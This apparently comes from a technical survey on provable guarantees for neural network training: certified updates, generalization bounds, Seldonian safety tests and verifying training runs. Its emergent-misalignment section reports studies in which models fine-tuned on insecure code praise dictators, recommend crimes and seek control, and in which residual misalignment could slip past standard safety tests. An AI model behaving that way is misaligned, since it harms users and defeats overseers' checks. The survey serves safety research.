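The search for the box again needs a smoother measure, so the method uses the total probability of the safe actions. If a state has k safe actions, this total must exceed k/(k + 1). With two safe actions and one unsafe one, the threshold is 2/3. Above it, at least one safe action has a probability above 1/3 and the unsafe one is below 1/3, so the agent, which takes the most probable action, acts safely. Below the threshold, the total doesn't determine whether the agent acts safely. An agent with probabilities of 45% and 15% for the safe actions and 40% for the unsafe one acts safely. With 38%, 23% and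 39%, the safe total is higher, but the agent chooses the unsafe action.

Anisimov and colleagues prove that every agent in the box acts safely on the old task. They assume finitely many states and actions, at least one safe action in each state, and an agent that always takes its most probable action. The proof does not require a full model of how actions change the environment.

The experiments used two small grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, the agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole, and the new task moves the holes. In Poisoned Apple, it collects good apples and avoids poisoned ones, and the new task moves the apples. The networks had two hidden layers of 64 or 256 units, and the table gives averages over ten runs.

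| Environment and method | Risky states handled safely, old task | Reward, old task | Reward, new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, before the update | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Frozen Lake, unconstrained | 88% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, EWC | 94% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, SafeAdapt | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple, before the update | 100% | 1.96 | −0.04 |
| Poisoned Apple, unconstrained | 93% | 0.91 | 0.96 |
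| Poisoned Apple, EWC | 93% | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| Poisoned Apple, SafeAdapt | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |

A few unsafe states can make most episodes unsafe. In Frozen Lake, the unconstrained agent was safe in 88% of the risky states but completed only 10% of its episodes on the old task safely. The guarantee does not cover reward, and in Poisoned Apple, SafeAdapt lost as much of the old reward as unconstrained training did. On a larger 8-by-8 lake, SafeAdapt stayed safe, but its success rate on the new task was 88%, compared with 100% for the other two methods.

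The method already needs a list of unsafe actions, so a developer could instead block those actions whenever the agent tries them, which would leave the parameters free to learn. Anisimov and colleagues object that blocking may hide the forgetting and makes safety depend on a mechanism that must run alongside the agent. For grid worlds this small, blocking seems the simpler choice.

### What the region costs

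SafeAdapt can list every risky state, but most requirements concern an average over a distribution that can't be listed in full. The search then uses a sample, and the certificate needs a margin for the difference between the sample average and the true one. If φ lies between 0 and 1, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use a margin of √(ln(1/β)/(2N)) for N examples and a failure probability β. With 1,000 examples and β = 1%, this is 4.8 percentage points, so a certified accuracy of 90% on the sample supports a claim of only about 85% on the distribution. The sample for this final check must also be separate from the data used to choose the box, or the box may suit that sample better than the task. InterContiNet has no such margin, and its guarantees apply only to the training data.

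Boxes also shrink as networks get deeper. Suppose f(1) is the product of several equal parameters and must stay between 0.7 and 0.9. A single parameter can vary over a range of 0.2, but two can vary over only 0.11 each, and ten over 0.025 each. These figures assume exact bounds. In real networks, interval arithmetic gives looser bounds, which shrink the boxes further. Early layers are affected most, because any uncertainty there passes through all the later ones, and in a deep network the early layers may be effectively frozen. *InTAct* (2025) avoids passing intervals through the whole network by protecting ranges of activations layer by layer, but the protection applies only while an input's activations stay within those ranges.

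Each further task can narrow the region, because the parameters must lie in all of the boxes at once. If a second task requires f(2) to be at most 1.5, w can only vary between 0.7 and 0.75. The region may shrink slowly in practice, since InterContiNet could still learn new tasks at the end of a sequence of 20. A developer who keeps some old data can also compute a new box around the latest parameters for all the tasks together, which may allow changes that the old boxes ruled out. With 15,000 stored examples, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' method outperformed A-GEM, an established method that also stores old data, on the hardest digit test.

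More data cannot correct an old requirement that was wrong. If f(1) should always have been 0.5, the projection keeps w at 0.7 no matter how many correct examples arrive, until someone changes the specification and computes a new region.

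## What success on the training data says about other inputs

A model that stored every training example and answered 0 to everything else would have zero training loss, but it would have learned nothing about new inputs. The *generalization gap* measures this kind of failure as the model's average loss on new examples from the same source minus its average loss on the training examples. Adding an upper bound on the gap to the measured training loss gives an upper bound on the average loss on new examples.

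### Algorithmic stability

A training procedure is *stable* if replacing any one training example changes the resulting model's loss on any input by at most a small amount ε. The expected gap between training loss and loss on new data is then at most ε. If we replace an old example with a new one, z, from the same source and retrain, the retrained model's loss on z equals, on average, the original model's training loss, because z is now an ordinary training example. The original model was not trained on z, so its average loss on z is its expected loss on new data. The expected gap is therefore the average difference between the two models' losses on z, which stability limits to ε.

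Suppose a model gives the same answer c to every input, and training sets c to the average of n labels between 0 and 1. Replacing one label moves c by at most 1/n, so the loss ½(c − y)² on any label y also changes by at most 1/n. The expected gap between the loss on new examples and the average loss on the training examples is therefore at most 1/n, which is 0.001 for 1,000 examples. If the labels are fair coin flips (0 or 1), the actual expected gap is 0.00025.

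Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, proved a similar bound for stochastic gradient descent that uses one example per step. They assume that the loss on every example is convex, that its slope is at most L and changes at a rate of at most β, and that no step size η(t) exceeds 2/β. After T steps,

ε ≤ (2L²/n)·(η(1) + … + η(T))

The proof compares two runs whose data differ in one example. Most steps use an example that both runs share, and for a convex loss such a step never moves the runs further apart. With probability 1/n, a step uses the example that differs. Each run then moves by at most η·L, so the distance between them grows by at most 2η·L. Adding up the expected growth over all steps and multiplying by the slope L gives the bound.

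With L = 1 and a constant step size of 0.01, each pass through the data adds 0.02 to the bound, so ten passes give 0.2 for any n. More data tightens the bound only if the developer also takes smaller steps or makes fewer passes.

The loss of a neural network is not convex, so a step on a shared example can multiply the distance between the runs by up to 1 + ηβ. At the edge of stability, where the sharpness hovers around 2/η, this factor is about 3 or more. Even a factor of 3 per step allows the distance to grow about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times over 100 steps, which makes the bound vacuous.

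Hardt and colleagues limit the growth by requiring a step size of at most c/t at step t. But 100,000 of these steps add up to only about 12 times the first one, so the parameters can hardly move. Even then, the bound can be vacuous. With L = 1, β = 100, c = 0.1 and 10,000 examples, it reaches 3.3 after 100,000 steps, although the theorem assumes that the loss never exceeds 1.

### Certifying stability for an actual run

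These bounds are loose because they allow for every possible dataset and every possible replacement. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, instead compute how stable training is on the data that the developer actually has. They use Abstract Gradient Training, the interval method for bounding the reachable parameters:

1. For several values of k, compute intervals for the parameters reachable with k of the n examples replaced.
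2. For each example in a separate validation set, bound the lowest and highest loss over those parameters. The difference is the most that the replacements could change the loss on that example.
3. Average the differences and add a margin for sampling error. The intervals for k + 1 replacements give U(k), which limits the instability of every dataset within k replacements of the actual one.
4. Find the largest value of e^(−βk)·U(k), where β is now a chosen discount rate, and multiply it by a correction factor.

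U(0) alone is not enough, because the actual dataset might be unusually stable. The discounted maximum, like the smooth sensitivity that Ghitu and Wicker use to set privacy noise, changes only slightly when one example changes, so its value on one random dataset is a reliable guide to its average. With β = 1/√n and 95% confidence, the correction factor is about 3.9 for any n.

The method assumes nothing about convexity or slopes, but its intervals must stay finite even when all the data could differ. Gradient clipping ensures this. For example, clipping each gradient entry to between -0.1 and 0.1 and taking 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.05 keeps every parameter within 0.5 of its starting value.

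The experiments used small two-class classifiers, most with one hidden layer of 16 units and 500 training examples. One separated odd from even handwritten digits in MNIST. Another separated animals from vehicles in ImageNet photographs, using features from a frozen ResNet-18. A third detected hate speech in tweets, using embeddings from a frozen language model (Gemma-4-E2B, Qwen-3.5-2B or Llama-3.2-1B).

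The bounds were orders of magnitude tighter than earlier sound ones, and computing them for 100 values of k took two to four seconds. On a synthetic dataset, they were competitive with numerical estimates that lack a proof, one of which repeatedly fell below the true gap. Stricter clipping tightened the bounds. They loosened as the number of hidden layers rose from one to five, because interval bounds widen with every layer. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker point out that a smaller bound may reflect tighter intervals rather than better generalization.

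The guarantee applies to the average gap over all the datasets the source could have produced. The paper also sketches a much looser bound on the gap for the particular model that was trained. With 500 examples and 95% confidence, this bound multiplies the worst certified change in loss by about 56.

A developer who only wants to judge that one model can more simply use the validation set that the method already sets aside. 500 validation examples are enough to bound the finished model's error rate directly, to within 5.5 percentage points at 95% confidence.

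### Compression bounds for language models

Another way to bound the gap is to compress the model, which avoids following the training run at all. At most 2^C models have a description of exactly C bits. If C is small compared with the amount of data, it is unlikely that any of these models fits the training data well by luck. Apart from a small extra term, the loss on new data is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

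training loss + Δ·√((C·ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2m))

Here m is the number of independent examples and Δ is the range of the loss. For a one-million-bit model trained on ten million examples, the second term is 0.19·Δ. For a model with a billion two-bit parameters and the same number of examples, it is 8.3·Δ, which is useless.

For a language model, the loss on a token is −log₂ of the probability that the model gave it, in bits. This loss has no upper limit, so researchers mix a small uniform probability into the model's predictions to make Δ finite.

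Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, computed the first bounds for language-model pretraining that beat random guessing. They treated whole documents as the independent examples and trained GPT-2 models of 124 to 849 million parameters in a highly compressible form. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, used tokens as the examples instead. Their dataset had 1.2 trillion tokens, so they could use ordinary LLaMA2 models with each parameter rounded to two bits.

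| Model | Unit of data | Proven bound, bits per token | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 124M, ordinary training | Documents | 70.76 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 124M, compressed training | Documents | 12.12 | 15.62 |
| LLaMA2-7B | Tokens | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2-13B | Tokens | 4.51 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2-70B | Tokens | 6.39 | 14.97 |

The ordinary GPT-2 performed best in the 2023 experiments but had the worst bound. It scored 4.35 bits on validation data, while the compressed model scored 10.53 and often wrote ungrammatical text.

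The 2024 bounds cover models that write well, but they bound a narrower quantity. Tokens in a text depend on one another, so the proof keeps every context from the data fixed and redraws only the next token. The bounds therefore apply to other ways those passages might have continued, but not to new passages. Lotfi and colleagues argue that the quantity is still informative, because many contexts allow many continuations. Across GPT-2 models of different sizes, an approximation of this quantity had a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks. The bounds were looser for the chat versions of LLaMA, the versions most people would use.

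The bound for LLaMA2-70B is worse than for the 7B model because it increases with the number of stored bits, while the dataset stays the same. In practice, developers train larger models on more data. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) studies models with about 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio that makes the best use of computation. As models grow at this ratio, the compressed size per token stays roughly constant or falls. The variation of the loss between tokens and the loss added by rounding the parameters, which are also parts of the bound, both shrink.

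They tested the theory on Pythia models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters. In a typical case, the bound on the gap is about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits), nearly as large as the training loss of about 2 nats. The observed gap is extremely small by comparison.

Better compression gives tighter bounds. *Requential Coding* (2026) compresses models with the help of self-generated training data and reports bounds that improve with model size even when the dataset is fixed, as the true test loss does. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) derives a model's description length from its losses during training. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) bounds the performance of optimised prompts rather than full models. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) and *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large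 Language Model Judges* (2026) extend the approach to the settings in their titles.

Even a perfectly tight bound on next-token loss would not limit rare bad behaviour. If a model's loss is 10 bits per token too high on one document in 10,000, its average loss rises by only 0.001 bits per token. The loss also measures only how well the model predicts text, not whether the text is harmful.

### A safety test on held-out data

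*Seldonian algorithms*, which Philip Thomas and colleagues presented in the journal *Science* in 2019, bound the unwanted behaviour itself. The user defines the behaviour, a permitted rate and a confidence level. The algorithm then does the following:

1. Split the data into a training part and a safety part.
2. Train a candidate model on the training part only.
3. Count the violations on the safety part and compute an upper confidence bound on the true rate.
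4. Return the model if the bound is within the permitted rate, and otherwise return no model.

The safety data was not used to choose the candidate, so the upper bound is the observed rate plus the same margin as for certified updates, √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)) for m cases. Suppose the permitted rate is 5% and the confidence is 95%. With 20 violations in 1,000 cases, the bound is 2% + 3.9% = 5.9%, so the algorithm returns no model. With 100 violations in 5,000 cases, the observed rate is still 2% but the bound is 3.7%, so the model passes.

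This formula holds for any quantity between 0 and 1. But for yes-or-no violations, an exact calculation gives about 2.9% in the first case, and the model would pass with 1,000 cases.

The 2017 preprint *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* says these algorithms tend to need too much data to be practical. It recommends quasi-Seldonian versions, whose confidence bounds hold only approximately but work with realistic amounts of data.

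The algorithm has at most a 5% chance of returning a model that violates the limit, but this guarantee does not hold across unlimited retries. If a developer tests 20 unacceptable candidates, each on fresh data, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 64%. Dividing δ by 20 for each test brings that chance back to at most 5%. The bound in the second case then rises to 4.4%, which is still below the limit.

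This test requires no knowledge of the model's size, depth or training, and it works for any behaviour that a program or a person can score. It is usually the most practical guarantee in this section for a finished model. However, it does not guarantee before training that any model will pass.

### Inputs from the same source

Guarantees from stability, compression and held-out tests all assume that new inputs come from the same distribution as the data. In the stability proof, the new example z can replace a training example only because both come from that distribution. Likewise, a safety test estimates the violation rate only for the mixture of cases it samples from.

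Suppose 98% of the safety cases are in English, and the model violates the rule in 1% of them. The other 2% are in another language, and the model violates the rule in 51% of those. The overall violation rate is 2%, and with 5,000 cases the model would typically pass. If half of its users write in the second language, the violation rate after release is 26%.

A limited change in the mix of inputs weakens the guarantee by a known amount. If no kind of input becomes more than twice as common, the violation rate can at most double, so a bound of 3.7% becomes about 7.5%. In the example, the second language becomes 25 times as common, which raises the bound to 93%. There is no bound for kinds of input that never occurred in the data.

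### Emergent misalignment

Language models regularly receive requests unlike those in their latest round of training, and that training can change their responses to such requests in surprising ways. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned aligned language models to write insecure code and found that the models then gave harmful answers to some questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes models that praise dictators and recommend crimes after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code.

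The controls make it unlikely that training on code by itself causes the effect. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that models trained on secure code did not show it, and that it largely disappeared when the same insecure code was presented as material for a security course.

All of this is consistent with a generalization bound. A bound for the fine-tuning would cover new coding requests of the same kind, on which the model could do exactly what it learned to do. It would not cover the questions about dictators, because they come from a different distribution.

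*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) lists later work that reproduced the effect in reasoning models and with other data, including bad medical advice and examples of cheating on tasks. It adds that even harmless data, such as an outdated classification of birds, can shift the identity a model adopts. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. The model's score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

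Such rates are hard to compare. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), they shift substantially when the same answers are scored with a different judge or threshold, and the usual measure does not separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. The kind of misbehaviour also depends on the training data. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice give directly harmful recommendations.

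Researchers disagree about why the effect spreads. One explanation is that the model already contains something like a harmful persona, which the narrow data activates. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found a small set of directions in a model's activations that existed before fine-tuning and were shared across four unrelated subjects. Removing these directions during fine-tuning prevented the broad misalignment, and adding them to the original model produced it. These results are strong evidence that the directions matter because they come from interventions, not only correlations.

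A second explanation is that bad behaviour in general is easier to learn than bad behaviour in one area. Work summarised in *Follow the Gradient* argues that "behave badly in general" is a more stable solution with a lower loss than "behave badly only in code". A third explanation is that the bad behaviour spreads as a by-product, because the parameter changes that serve the narrow task also affect other answers, as the neural tangent kernel would predict. These explanations can overlap, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* notes that each rests on a different combination of models, data and training, so the existing results are not enough to choose between them.

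Harmless training data can hide misalignment caused by narrow training. Some critics consider training on purely narrow data unrealistic and recommend mixing in harmless examples. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. Misalignment fell substantially on the standard questions but persisted at a low rate when prompts resembled the insecure code data. The same sequence of training gave a similar result on DeepSeek-V3.1.

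Such a model could pass a held-out safety test made up of the standard questions, and the test's confidence bound would be correct for those questions. To cover the remaining cases, the developer would have to include prompts that resemble the insecure code, so they would need to know what the model had trained on.

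## Whether the code that ran is the algorithm that was proved

Most of the proofs so far assume that training follows its formulas exactly. A real training run is a large program that may use thousands of chips. It can depart from the proved algorithm because of coding errors, rounding, or chips adding numbers in a different order each time. An outsider also has to consider that the developer may have used data or settings other than those stated.

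### Coding errors, rounding and the order of additions

Coding errors are hard to notice because training can go badly for many other reasons. *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* (Selsam, Liang and Dill, 2017) describes a fault in Theano, a machine-learning library then almost ten years old. The loss of one model kept diverging in the middle of training. The Theano team experimented and compared other systems before agreeing that the library was probably at fault, and had not found the cause when the paper appeared.

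Some errors do not stop the program from running. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network that should add a separate offset to each class's score but adds the offsets along the wrong axis of the table of scores. With ten classes and a batch of ten examples, the program runs normally but gives each example its own offset instead.

Rounding errors are small, but they can accumulate. In the one-parameter network with η = 0.2, each step halves any existing error in w. If rounding adds at most 10⁻⁷ per step, the total error stays below 2 × 10⁻⁷ however long the run lasts. In a deep network, a step can enlarge existing errors, so there is generally no such limit.

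The order of additions matters because rounding happens after each one. Computers store most numbers in *floating-point* form, with a fixed number of significant digits. In the common 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers near 100 million are 8 apart. The sum of 100,000,000, −100,000,000 and 1 therefore depends on the grouping:

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) = 0

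The exact value of the bracket in the second line is −99,999,999, which rounds to −100,000,000. If this sum is the input to a ReLU, the unit is on in one case and off in the other, so a training step changes different parameters. When many chips share a sum, the order of addition can depend on which chip finishes first, so two runs can end with different models even if nobody has tampered with either.

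Rounding can also make a proven bound false. Adding 1 to 100,000,000 in this format gives an upper bound of 100,000,000, which is below the true sum. A sound program has to round lower bounds down and upper bounds up, in this case to 100,000,008. George and colleagues recount that Jia and Rinard used numerical errors in 2020 to refute claims that networks were robust.

### Certigrad

Selsam and colleagues addressed coding errors with Lean, a *proof assistant*. In a proof assistant, people write programs, state theorems about them and build proofs that a small checking program confirms. One of their examples is the slope of the function log(1 + eˣ). A programmer who enters the formula 1/(1 + eˣ) and tries to prove it correct ends up having to show that

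1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ)

This is false, and the right-hand side is the correct formula. A test at x = 0 would have missed the error, because both sides equal ½ there.

The Certigrad system trains models that make random choices during the computation. The loss is an average over these choices, but the program computes a gradient only for the choices it drew. Its main theorem is that these sampled gradients are *unbiased*, which means that their average equals the gradient of the average loss. For example, if each step in training the one-parameter network picks one of the two examples at random, the sampled gradient at w = 0.6 is −0.4 or 0.4. The average of these is 0, which is the gradient of the average loss.

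The theorem requires the relevant gradients and integrals to exist, and another program proves that they do for particular models. Selsam and colleagues first verified a simple version of the algorithm, then a faster one. While proving the faster version correct, they found and fixed two coding errors.

Certigrad's proof treats all numbers as exact, but the running program uses floating-point numbers. Selsam and colleagues concede that this technically invalidates the specification. They also assumed standard mathematical facts without proving them, which requires care. For example, assuming that x/x = 1 for every x, including 0, would allow a proof that 0 = 1, and from that a proof of anything.

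When training a small model of handwritten digits, the verified program, Certigrad, reduced the loss at the same rate as TensorFlow, a standard library, and took 7% longer per epoch. Both ran on two processor cores. The proof adds no running time because Lean checks it only once. But Certigrad got much of its speed from an unverified library for matrix operations, so the theorem holds only if that library is also correct.

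### A verified loss for rules about time

The losses that translate written rules into training objectives can also contain coding errors. Chevallier, Whyte and Fleuriot (2022), in *Constrained Training of Neural Networks via Theorem Proving*, examined a program that trains movements to follow rules such as "always stay away from this point". Its code defined "not equal" differently from the paper that described the program, and left out that paper's loss for "until".

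Chevallier, Whyte and Fleuriot defined their own loss in Isabelle, another proof assistant. It replaces the maximum of two numbers with a smooth function:

γ·log(e^(a/γ) + e^(b/γ))

This approaches the larger of a and b as γ shrinks to zero. They proved that the loss tends to zero as γ does if and only if the path satisfies the rule, and that a second function computes the loss's derivative. Isabelle then generated code for both functions, which the training program calls at each step, so no one has to copy the formulas by hand.

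The generated code uses floating-point numbers, so it can still fail where exact arithmetic would not. With γ = 0.005, a = 4 and b = 4.1, the formula requires e⁸⁰⁰, which is too large for even the 64-bit format. *Formally Verified Neurosymbolic Trajectory Learning via Tensor-based Linear Temporal Logic* (Chevallier, Smola and colleagues, 2025) therefore generates the code from another formula, which uses only the difference between a and b and here requires only e²⁰. Isabelle proves that the two formulas agree for exact numbers. The newer code was also at least ten times as fast as the first version, which took up to a few hours for complicated rules.

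A correct loss did not ensure that the trained paths obeyed their rules. In the 2022 tests, two of the trained paths slightly broke their rules because the other part of the loss pulled them towards a demonstrated path. Giving the rule four times the weight corrected one of them. In a later experiment by Chevallier and colleagues, a path had to stay outside a disc. Without a speed limit, the path sped up and crossed the disc between two sampled moments. The loss was still zero because the rule, though correctly coded, covered only the sampled moments.

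In *GradSTL*, Chevallier, Smola and colleagues (2025) used the same approach for rules with time limits in seconds and for samples taken at irregular intervals. A developer can then take more samples where a violation is likely, which narrows this gap but does not close it.

### Networks and optimisers in Lean

TorchLean, by George and colleagues, covers more of the training program. It uses a single definition of the network for training, differentiation and verification, because a proof about an exported copy may not hold for the network that runs. It also proves that if the derivative rule for each basic operation is correct, the program's gradient for the whole network is correct. This theorem again assumes exact arithmetic.

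To account for rounding, TorchLean includes a model of 32-bit arithmetic that reproduces every bit. George and colleagues prove that its core operations return the exact result, correctly rounded, unless a number overflows or is undefined. However, one stage of training a controller took about 1,212 seconds with this arithmetic, about 80,000 times as long as the 0.015 seconds it took in ordinary Python.

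A practical run can use graphics processors, but the proof does not cover their code. TorchLean lists as an assumption that this code agrees with the proved definitions, including on the order of additions. The agreement remains unproved, but developers can see from the assumption which parts still need testing.

Related projects work on other parts of the problem. *FloatLib* (2026) develops verified floating-point arithmetic in Lean. *ProofLoom* (2026) aims to automatically translate research on stochastic optimisation into machine-checked form. *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research* (2026) includes a 7,384-line Lean proof that an accelerated form of gradient descent converges. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, so it rules out mistakes in the mathematics but not in a program that uses the method.

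### Cryptographic proofs of training

Verifying a program doesn't help outsiders if the developer ran a different one. To let outsiders check the run, the developer can first publish a *commitment* to the data, settings and starting parameters, which is a short string that reveals nothing about them but would not match if anyone changed them later. The developer then has to show that the final model came from a run on the committed items.

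A *zero-knowledge proof* can show this without revealing the data or the parameters, and without the checker repeating the training. Checking can take less work than computing. Suppose a developer claims that the product of two tables A and B is C, each with 1,000 rows and columns. Recomputing the product takes a billion multiplications. The checker can instead pick a list r of 1,000 random numbers and compare A·(B·r) with C·r, which takes three million. If C is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ, provided the numbers are drawn from a large enough range.

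Proof systems apply related checks to every operation in a training step. They usually work with whole numbers, so the developer has to train in a suitably rounded format. Whole numbers have the advantage of giving the same sum in any order.

*zkDL* (2023) reports proofs in less than a second per training step for an eight-layer network with 10 million parameters and batches of 64. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) puts the time for this system at tens of seconds. If the shorter time grew in proportion to the parameters and the tokens, proving a single training step of the language model VaultGemma could take about 26 years on the same hardware.

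Proving each step separately would also make the full proof very long. Kaizen, which Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids this by *recursion*. Each step's proof shows that the step was correct and that a valid proof existed for the step before, so a checker needs only the last proof. According to *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023), Kaizen produces proofs 43 times as fast as other recursive systems and uses 224 times less memory. *A Survey on the Applications of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2024) reports that Kaizen can handle VGG-11, an image network.

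Anyone checking the proof has to trust both the cryptographic assumptions and the software that turns training into equations. If that software leaves out an equation, a false proof could pass.

### Trusted hardware

Some processors can provide evidence of which program they ran, a feature called *attestation*. The processor computes a fingerprint of the program as it loads, protects the program's memory from the rest of the machine, and signs a report with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. If the program also records fingerprints of its data and its final parameters, the report links the program, the data and the parameters. Attestation takes far less computation than producing a cryptographic proof.

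The verifier has to trust the manufacturer and the secrecy of the key, because anyone with a key can sign a report about a run that never happened. In 2018, researchers extracted such keys from Intel processors with an attack called Foreshadow. A large run also needs protection on every chip and on the connections between them. Attestation does not detect coding errors, since the processor signs the program's fingerprint whether or not the program is faulty.

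### Repeating the run

An auditor who has the data and the program can train the model again and compare the results. But *Hawkeye* (2026) points out that even a correct rerun may not match the original bit for bit if it uses different hardware, or the same hardware with a different schedule. A mismatch therefore doesn't prove cheating, but accepting small differences would leave room for small manipulations.

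Two methods make the runs match exactly. *Verde* (2025) fixes the order of the floating-point operations, which made training a Llama model with a billion parameters take 1.6 times as long. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) computes in a more precise format and then rounds, which removes most small differences. For example, 0.4121 and 0.4122 both round to 0.41, but 0.4149 and 0.4151 round to different numbers. In such close cases, the developer has to record which way each number was rounded, and the auditor has to round it the same way. Training GPT-2 this way took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, but the method needs higher precision than the training itself, whereas Verde's also works with low-precision training.

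If training can be reproduced exactly, a referee can settle a dispute about the result without repeating the whole run. Suppose two parties train the same model for 100,000 steps and get different results. The referee compares their parameters at the halfway point, then halfway through the part where they diverged, and so on, and finds the first disputed step in about 17 comparisons. The referee then repeats only that step. This works as long as at least one party is honest.

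| Evidence | What the verifier has to trust | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic proof | The cryptography and the translation into equations | Far more computation than the training |
| Attestation | The manufacturer and the secrecy of its keys | One leaked key allows false reports |
| Repeated run | The auditor, or at least one of the competing parties | At least one more full run, with access to the data |

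### What such evidence adds to a guarantee

All three methods show that a certain procedure ran on certain data, but not that the procedure produces good behaviour. A developer could prove that the one-parameter network reached w = 0.6 by correct training steps, and both of its answers would still be wrong. Proving that a model was trained on insecure code would not make the model any less misaligned. Knowing about that code would help testers choose their prompts, but a zero-knowledge proof hides the data, so the developer would have to disclose it separately.

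A guarantee about a training procedure depends on evidence that the procedure was followed. VaultGemma's privacy guarantee holds only if the program clipped every gradient and added the stated noise, and the final parameters alone do not prove that it did. The same is true of the parameter intervals from Abstract Gradient Training, which assume a particular starting point, data order and learning rate. A guarantee about the finished model requires much less evidence, because anyone with the parameters can repeat the verification, and users only need to know that the deployed model has those parameters.

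A developer can get around a guarantee that holds only with high probability by trying many random seeds. Suppose a theorem shows that 99% of runs meet a specification. If a developer trains 100 models with different seeds, there is a 63% chance that at least one fails, and a dishonest developer could release that one with a valid proof that its run followed the procedure. To prevent this, the developer should commit to the data and settings before taking the seed from a public source of unpredictable random numbers.
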